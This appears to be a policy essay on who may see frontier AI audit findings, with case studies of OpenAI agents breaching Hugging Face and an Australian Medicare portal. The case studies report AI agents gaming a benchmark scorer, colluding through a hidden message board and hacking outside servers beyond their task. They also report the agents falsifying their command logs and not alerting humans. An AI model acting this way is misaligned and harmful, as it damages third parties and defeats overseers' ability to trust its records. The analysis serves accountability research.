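# Access to the findings of frontier AI audits: who may see them, on what terms and at what cost

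## What an AI audit produces and who is affected by it

In an AI audit, outsiders with access to non-public information examine an AI system or the company behind it. The audits that matter most are of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones. The developers of these systems are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies. An outside evaluator is an organisation that examines developers and is independent of them. It may be a government institute, a non-profit or a commercial firm. Some evaluators test a model in the weeks before its release, and some reconstruct what happened in an incident. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, with access close to that of its own staff.

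*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "audit" for something stricter: a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices by a third party with deep and secure access. In January 2026 it said that such auditing did not yet exist. (Several of these writers work for evaluators, so they have an interest in more of it.) The looser sense is more useful for the question of who may see the results, because even a modest three-week test produces material that a few people hold and many others would like to read.

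### From transcripts to summaries

An audit's findings consist of primary data, meaning the logs, transcripts, test results and internal papers it collects, and analysis, meaning what the evaluator concludes from them. For example, to find out whether a model can break into computer networks, an evaluator might build a practice network, let the model attack it several hundred times and keep a transcript of each attempt. Each transcript includes every command the model issued and, if the developer allows it, the model's written reasoning between commands. A script scores the attempts. The developer also provides some documents about its safeguards, and the evaluator interviews a few of its staff. The transcripts, scores, documents and interviews are all primary data.

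Deeper audits produce more primary data. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, based on how little the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest, which they think achievable now, the auditor spends a few weeks querying the model through an interface much like a customer's and relies heavily on the company's written statements. The second level takes months and includes samples of training logs, records of who approved a release and why, and information on past incidents. The top two levels would add continuous access to internal messages about safety and, eventually, logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A deeper audit is more useful to outsiders, but it also leaves the evaluator holding more material that the developer has reason to protect.

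The evaluator writes a report from those files. Brundage and colleagues propose that it state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommended repairs. The scope should include anything left out and whether that was because access was refused. Someone then redacts the report, removing the passages that others may not read, and someone writes a summary for the public.

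Each step from the transcripts to the full report to the summary loses detail. One sample conclusion for a low-level audit is that there was "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Someone with only the summary can't check that conclusion. A reader of the full report can find out how many attempts it is based on and whether the developer's safeguards were switched on. A reader of the transcripts can also see whether the model failed because the task was beyond it, the practice network crashed, or the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

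A summary of an audit can be true and still mislead if it leaves out the scope and the exact configuration tested. Developers run many systems at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so a clean result for the flagship may have little bearing on their riskiest system. A later change to a filter or a tool can also make the result obsolete within days.

An evaluator's access to a developer's models, documents and staff is separate from everyone else's access to the findings. An evaluator with extensive access may have signed away the right to publish, while a researcher using only a customer account can publish whatever she likes. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant privileged access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and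 publication of the results. So deeper access for evaluators, which most proposals ask for, does not by itself give the findings to the people a system might hurt.

### Who might receive the findings

The developer nearly always gets the findings, since it needs them to fix what is wrong. A regulator may want them to check that the company obeys the law. Other states have a similar interest because people in their territory use the system or are exposed to it, but they are in a weaker position because the regulator that can demand documents is accountable to a different public. Parties who have already been harmed want to know what happened so they can repair the damage or claim compensation. Customers, insurers and investors want to know whether to buy, insure or invest. Researchers want to repeat the tests. The public has to decide, among other things, what to ask of its politicians.

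An affected party is a person, company, public or state that bears harm or risk from an AI system it does not control. It may also be a customer, such as a bank that licenses a model, or it may have no other role, such as a hospital whose network is breached by someone else's AI agent.

Brundage and colleagues propose tiered access. The company's board, the relevant executives and "in some cases" regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could have a lightly redacted version. Everyone else would get the shortest document, a public summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. This seems somewhat at odds with the paper's opening, which describes people outside the companies as the most affected by these systems and as having little ability to scrutinise or contest the outcomes.

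There are good reasons for tiers. Full findings can contain trade secrets, descriptions of unfixed security weaknesses and, in fields such as biological weapons, test questions and answers that are themselves dangerous. Published test material also becomes unreliable for future tests, because developers may train later models on it, accidentally or deliberately. These are strong arguments against posting all the transcripts online, but much weaker arguments against giving the hospital the logs of what the agent did inside the hospital's own network, where the secrets are largely the hospital's. Whether a tier is justified depends on the specific material and recipient, so ranking recipients by general trustworthiness is not enough.

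Anyone who sets up an arrangement for sharing findings has to settle four questions, if only by leaving them open:

- Who is entitled to see the findings?
- What do they get: primary data, the full analysis, a redacted copy or a summary?
- On what terms, and at what cost?
- Who can enforce the entitlement if the developer refuses?

The two standards for access are equal terms and reasonable cost. Terms are equal when parties in the same position get the same material, at the same time and under the same conditions. A cost is reasonable when it does not exceed the expense of supplying the material, excluding the audit itself, and does not deter those entitled to it. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is fairly specific about what each recipient gets but has little detail on enforcement. They would send disputes over redaction to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body that they urge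 governments to create. Until that body exists, an outsider who suspects that the summary makes the company look better than the findings justify would have nobody in particular to complain to.

### Information asymmetry, and why silence does not cure it

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot easily find out. A developer's staff know how often the model ignored its instructions in testing and which safeguards they loosened before launch. The bank that licenses the model does not know this, and the bank's customers know even less. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which careless developers make the same claims as careful ones while spending less, and buyers cannot tell them apart. An audit by itself informs only the evaluator, and everyone else learns nothing new until the findings are shared with them.

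According to a well-known argument, the gap should close without a law requiring it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and product quality and Milgrom in one on good and bad news. Both considered a seller who knows a product's quality and may withhold that information but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever the seller discloses. If disclosure is also free and buyers know that the seller has the information, every seller except the worst will disclose it, and buyers can safely assume that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality.

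In a hypothetical example, three developers each want one year of insurance against an accident that would cost $100 million. The chance of the accident is 1% at developer A, 5% at B and 9% at C, so fair premiums would be $1 million, $5 million and $9 million. The insurer knows the three risk levels but not which developer has which, so it charges every developer that doesn't disclose its risk the average fair premium of all those that don't.

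| Developer | Chance of accident | Premium if all are silent | Premium once A discloses | Premium once A and B disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $5m | $1m | $1m |
| B | 5% | $5m | $7m | $5m |
| C | 9% | $5m | $7m | $9m |

A gains $4 million by showing its audit, so it does. The insurer then charges B and C for their average risk, which is 7%. B's own risk is only 5%, so it shows its audit too. The insurer now knows that the remaining developer is C and charges it for its own risk. The same reasoning applies to any number of developers. As long as those withholding their audits differ in risk, the safest of them is charged for an average risk higher than its own and gains by showing its audit. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only when all the developers still withholding their audits share the highest level of risk.

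This does not describe the AI industry, because the conditions do not hold there. If it did, a right of access to audit findings would be close to pointless. The example shows what happens when the conditions fail.

If the insurer can't check claims about risk, C can announce a risk of 1% as easily as A can. The insurer then learns to ignore all such announcements, and everyone is back at $5 million. Audits remedy this, provided that the evaluator's own statement reaches the reader. A summary written by the developer's staff is another unchecked claim, which is why Brundage and colleagues want the evaluator to attest that the summary is fair.

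Now suppose the claims can be checked, but disclosure costs $3 million in fees, lost secrets or expected lawsuits. A still discloses, because its $1 million premium plus the $3 million cost is less than the $5 million it would pay if it stayed quiet. B stays quiet, because disclosing would bring its total to $8 million, while staying quiet alongside C costs it $7 million. The insurer can then no longer tell B, the middling developer, from C, the dangerous one, and C pays $2 million less than it should. If disclosure costs $7 million, A stays quiet too. Lawsuits are a plausible part of that cost. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores what AI companies disclose, suggests that publishing test results about risk could expose a company to legal claims from the people and businesses those risks later harm.

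Or suppose that disclosure is free and checkable, but the insurer doesn't notice that C has published nothing and keeps charging silent developers $5 million. C then saves $4 million by keeping quiet. Readers can notice that findings are missing only if they know to expect them. Companies sometimes use evaluators without naming them, according to Brundage and colleagues, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company buried an audit or never had one. Financial auditors have a rule for a similar problem within an audit. If a client refuses access without good reason, the auditor draws an adverse inference and reflects it in the opinion. Brundage and colleagues would apply that rule to AI audits, so that a trained auditor would exercise the suspicion that Grossman and Milgrom expected of every buyer.

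A last difficulty is that all the pressure to disclose in the example comes from the insurer, which can raise the developer's premium. A hospital that the developer's agent might one day break into has no contract with the developer, and so no price to raise. A developer that wants a lower premium can also show its audit to the insurer alone, under a confidentiality agreement. Unravelling then works perfectly between the developer and the insurer, but the hospital learns nothing about what the audit found.

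### What developers and evaluators publish now

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and called public reporting "sparse and inconsistent". Developers usually publish a system card, a document on a model's behaviour and risks, with each new model. Some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and details of method are often missing. Neither companies nor evaluators typically publish a substantive threat model, an account of who might do what harm with the system and how. The assessments also cover a system only at one point in time, and companies often update it without giving evaluators access to assess it again.

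In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 25 earlier papers to identify six items that any report on an evaluation should cover, then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. A report got 2 for covering an item thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. They scored only the reporting, so a report that said it had no review and explained why could get a 2 for review.

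| Item | What a report should give | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope, purpose, and when the result goes out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Level of access to the system, time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
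| Review | Independent checks, and a way to submit corrections | 1.10 |

Readers can generally learn what the evaluators tested and roughly how, but seldom what the evaluators were unable to see or who was paying them. Readers most need those two facts to judge whether a favourable result means much. Of the twenty documents, the seven from outside bodies (the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes) all scored zero for integrity. The other thirteen were developers' own papers and cards. Only three of these scored any marks for integrity, and those three mostly described the terms for people who supplied human comparison scores. Of the 21 laws, international statements and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for reporting on integrity and two for reporting on access.

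The scale is coarse, and the newest report in the sample dates from February 2025. The paper also leaves aside who should receive an audit card. According to its ten interviews with specialists, other evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers lack the time and often the technical background, and read the reports only at a high level. Access alone may therefore not be enough, since a state or a hospital that obtained the full findings might need to hire someone to explain them.

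The transparency index covers more topics in less depth. Wan and colleagues published its third edition in December 2025, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from training data to whistleblower policies. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM's score isn't evidence that its models are less risky than other companies' models. It also covers the flagship models of May 2025, which are now old.

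The pattern within the scores looks like unravelling that started and then stalled. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, which help to sell the models. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risk (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI). Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI were among those that did not. So for most of the companies, an outsider at that time could not have asked for a risk audit by name.

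Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the wide spread in scores to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to any industry-wide incentive. This may dismiss incentives too quickly. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and business buyers are the most likely to read the documents, ask about the gaps and switch suppliers. The 1981 argument depends on this kind of pressure. But Amazon belongs to the same group and scored 39, and thirteen companies are too few to settle the question.

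The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Some of the fall must come from a harder test. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, in several cases to make them stricter. The set of companies also changed, so the averages are hard to compare across years. Two other changes do not depend on the scoring. The number of companies that prepared their own disclosures for the index fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers in 2025, published figures in 2024 for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but not in 2025.

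## What Hugging Face and the public learned about the July 2026 breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, issuing commands and reading the results. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Its servers recorded what the agents did there, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions, their written reasoning and most of their messages to each other. Nobody had agreed in advance what a company in Hugging Face's position should get to see.

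### How the agents got in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the most its models could do. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only connection to the outside was a program for installing software packages.

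*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Many of the tasks were impossible (ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%), and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for one another in the package program, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

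Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without attacking anything. This would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scoring checked only for the strings. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's scoring did not include.

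The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other test runs there, with clues about the scorer. On 9 July they took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, and used it as an outside base. The next day one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server expose private files, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

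Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

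At least 96 agents, about 7% of those whose transcripts the investigators had, also falsified part of the record of their own commands. The falsifications were small tests, easy to spot, and seem to have been meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Still, even someone with the complete transcripts of a similar incident can't assume they are accurate.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after locking the agents out. By then the company had worked through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, closed the entry points and reported the incident to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack, but it did not know which model was involved or whose it was.

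OpenAI knew different parts of what had happened. According to Wijk and colleagues, it investigated after an outage of the package program on 4 July and found that agents had gained administrator access. It wiped the program's stored data on 6 July and let the experiments restart the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

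Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face went public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

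In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and directly afterwards wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which seems to imply that the team discovered that attack itself. If Fortune and Willison are right, the team discovered only the intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* emphasizes the delay. On the available evidence, OpenAI was unaware of its role, rather than concealing it, for at least the first five of those days, up to Hugging Face's announcement. Even with a right of access, Hugging Face could not have used it during that time because it did not know whom to ask. Such a right is therefore of little use unless the developer must also monitor its own agents well enough to notice whom those agents have harmed.

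After 21 July, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for "far more details", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted a detailed transcript, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" once its review was complete. It published the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face had ended the attack and the same day that METR and Redwood's report appeared. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

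### What Hugging Face got from OpenAI

Hugging Face gathered its best evidence itself, rather than getting it from OpenAI. On 28 July it published a technical timeline, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. While stopping the attack, its staff copied some of the agents' logs from the hijacked Modal sandbox. Without these, Hugging Face would have had only its own records. Staff matched the copied logs against the company's platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

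Hugging Face also had trouble reading the logs. It first tried leading commercial models (Anthropic's, according to Tom's Hardware), which blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. METR and Redwood later ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which switched the filters off for the investigation. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted cyber defenders only after Hugging Face had begun its analysis.

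OpenAI says it worked with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation and contributed to its timeline. Neither company has published a list of the material OpenAI gave Hugging Face or said whether it included transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. As of 27 July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). The request for traces suggests that Hugging Face lacked them, though it may have had some that it was not free to publish.

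Neither company has pointed to a law or contract that entitled Hugging Face to anything from OpenAI. Everything OpenAI describes giving it looks voluntary. Hugging Face could presumably sue and ask a court to order OpenAI to produce documents, but that is slow, expensive and awkward for a company that was relying on OpenAI's help. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A prosecution would give the evidence to the government first, and Hugging Face might wait a long time to see it.

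Hugging Face could use its own logs to check OpenAI's account of events on the Hugging Face platform, and for those events the logs were probably better evidence than anything OpenAI could offer. It could not check what happened inside OpenAI, and its logs could not show why the agents broke in. Hugging Face concluded that they had come to steal the test solutions, which was a sensible inference from the five datasets they opened, and OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. But Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, found that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Defenders would want to know the motive when judging what else such agents might target.

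In software security, whoever finds a flaw in a product customarily tells its maker privately so that the maker can repair it. OpenAI did this with JFrog, the company behind the package program. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting a list of flaws. There is no comparable custom of giving the victim of a break-in the attacker's own records, mainly because attackers do not usually come forward.

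On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners directly. Wijk and colleagues left some search terms out of their report because the terms named third-party services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents had hacked other targets. So the public does not know who all the affected parties are or what OpenAI told each of them.

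### Six days inside OpenAI

On 28 July, while OpenAI was still reviewing the incident, METR published a proposal on how independent researchers could investigate cases like this one. It covers what questions they should answer, what access they might need and how they should share the results. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further under other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and ask whether the developer's remedies would remove it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested narrower first investigations to give the public and other parties the basic facts sooner.

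The next day METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on a narrow scope of seven questions, six of them close to METR's own. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. A separate review of OpenAI's monitoring followed in the autumn. OpenAI also chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, although by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising its systems after 13 July.

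The researchers were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding the material incomplete and OpenAI kept inviting them back.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the agents' activity | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% | Agents' reasoning clearer, but not how well they coordinated |
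| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | Order of events clear, falsified records discovered |

OpenAI's staff had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from their nearly complete copy of the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. With the larger set of transcripts from August, the same test found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more.

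This check is clever and other investigators could copy it, but it works only with a second source to compare with the first. Someone who had received only the 285 transcripts, with an assurance that these were the relevant ones, could not have discovered that most of the activity was missing.

The researchers had asked for broader data on 3 August and offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. Twelve days later it supplied a nearly complete set. If the investigation had ended on schedule, or after the second visit, the public would not have learned that agents had successfully falsified their records. OpenAI deserves credit for reopening the question, but the decision was OpenAI's because the researchers could request data but not retrieve it from the company's systems.

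They also could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI says it also closed the model to its own researchers. This may well have been prudent, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same again in a similar situation.

Most transcripts were also very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so the three researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and one described an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's private files without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that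 the agents deceived them deliberately, although they noticed no such deception.

The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no other payment. Hugging Face would need computing on a similar scale to read the same transcripts.

### Redactions and edits

The agreement let OpenAI redact any information that was not already public, except the description of the investigation's broad scope and terms. Nearly everything the investigators saw was non-public, so OpenAI could remove it. OpenAI took out some quantities, details of how the research model was trained and used, and parts of the methods. The private version of the report had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. Schulman did not receive his transcript.

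The investigators state on the first page that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful and more than most audit reports offer, but readers have to take the investigators' word for it.

OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and Wijk and colleagues responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes surely improved the report. OpenAI's comments on the second draft came with the larger test that confirmed how incomplete the transcripts were, which suggests it was not trying to hide the problem. But edits are harder to judge than redactions, because an honest author can mark where information was removed, but readers can't tell if a finding has been moved from the first page to the sixtieth. The statement on the first page covers only missing information. A published list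 of the changes OpenAI asked for would let readers judge the edits themselves.

The investigators admit in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they knew their work "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

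No outsider checked OpenAI's own report in the same way. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Perhaps the most important claim, for readers who want to know whether this could happen again with a public product, is that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators thought it likely that the cyber filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

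### Restraint or a duty to disclose

The case for restraint is stronger than it first looks, because a slightly gentler report now might lead to several more later. OpenAI gave the researchers access by choice, and other developers were watching. If the first company to do this after a serious incident comes out of it badly, the next will consult its lawyers and publish only a short statement, and outsiders will learn nothing about how the agents reasoned.

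All of this depends on the developer being able to refuse access. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI, not the researchers, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law requiring developers to grant access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air crashes, when an incident passes a set level of severity. An airline that dislikes one of the board's reports cannot keep investigators out the next time, so they have less reason to soften their findings.

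A duty to disclose could discourage developers from tracing attacks to their own systems. OpenAI traced this attack to its own agents, which Hugging Face had been unable to do with 17,000 recorded actions. If finding such a link automatically brought an investigation and a lawsuit, a developer might not look very hard, or might keep fewer logs. The duty would therefore need to come with a duty to keep records, and with penalties for concealment large enough to deter it. American aviation law also reduces the legal risk of an investigation by barring the use of the board's final reports in suits for damages. Under a similar rule for AI, Hugging Face would get the facts sooner but would have to prove them again in court if it wanted compensation.

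The fear of deterring developers from coming forward deserves more weight when only the developer knows that something went wrong, because its willingness to come forward is then valuable. In this case, the victim had apparently announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. OpenAI therefore could not have kept the incident secret by turning METR away, though it could have left the public with only its own account.

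The victim's claim to access also differs from the public's. Hugging Face needed to know within days which credentials to replace and which customers to warn. The records that would have shown this mostly concerned its own systems, like the hospital's logs in the earlier example. Handing them over need not wait for a decision about how much of the agents' reasoning the public may read.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise on what the public sees. Developers would keep a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would have editorial control, so that findings aren't removed merely because they are unfavourable, and would state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Serious problems that the developer fails to resolve would go to a government body. This would fix much of what is unsatisfactory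 about the August report, but the main recommendations don't entitle a company that has been hacked to see more than the public report.

The United States Senate has also taken evidence on the incident. On 30 September METR published the written testimony of its president, Chris Painter, which covers the incident, similar problems across the industry and how to anticipate future ones. Unlike METR, a Senate committee can subpoena documents, but any it obtains belong to the committee, and Hugging Face would have no right to copies.

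## What Australia was told about the Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Although Australia, unlike Hugging Face, has police, a parliament and an intelligence service, it learned of the breach only when OpenAI chose to write to it, which no Australian law required.

### From the break-in to the announcement

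The best public timeline is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried unsuccessfully to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public query page. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, took non-public statistics, and created a small test file on the server.

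Services Australia did not notice. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, while reviewing its agents' past activity. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the breach did not come up, as Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* relates from reporting by Guardian Australia. (Altman may not have known about it himself.)

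At 2.42 am on 10 September, Canberra time, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia mailbox for tip-offs from the public about security flaws. Staff checked it once a day, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and he told the public on 24 September.

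| Period | Days | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and a growing number of Australian officials |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent its 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". That would be a poor reason to delay a warning, even if it were a fair one for delaying a full report. Other attackers could have exploited the flaw in the portal throughout that time, and Services Australia did not need a finished analysis to take the page offline.

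The choice of mailbox makes more sense if OpenAI saw itself as reporting a flaw. Security researchers send their reports to such addresses, and the email was fairly normal by their standards. It described the flaw and what the model had read, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI's agent had also used the flaw to break in, and a government expects to hear about an intrusion from someone more senior, through a channel that somebody is watching. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, more or less conceded this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff saw a technical situation and looked for technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties at once, even before it fully understood what had happened.

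The public would have waited longer to learn of the breach if it had depended on OpenAI. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Cases that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The delay has a good reason, since publicising an open flaw invites others to use it, but it also means that the public hears last about the incidents that had victims.

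### What OpenAI handed over

Albanese publicly complained that the notice was late and went to a public mailbox. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI for the agents' traces, but no Australian minister seems to have made a similar request in public, though officials may well have made one in private. OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence" in its first email, and told ITPro in September that it was providing technical information to help the investigations. It is not publicly known whether this material included the agent's commands or its written reasoning.

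Those records probably matter more here than they did for Hugging Face, which caught its intruders within days and had its own logs. Many organisations keep detailed server logs for only a few months, so after an 84-day delay a victim may have lost some of its own evidence. The developer may then have the only complete copy.

In the email, OpenAI also told Australia that the company's review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or set up lasting access. A reader could not tell from the email alone how thorough that review had been.

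OpenAI apologised at the hearing and made some promises. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon. Kwon promised fuller answers to the technical questions later. When one MP asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the notification email, Kwon did not think so but offered to check. Days later Guardian Australia, citing a source, reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text. The matter is trivial, but the committee had no way of catching the mistake by itself.

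Australia also could not check how many other Australian sites OpenAI's agents had entered. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reported that the government knew of at least four in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given notice of a sixth by 10 October and was still reviewing tests going back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. Australia has to rely on both companies' own accounts of what they did and did not find.

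### What Australians were told

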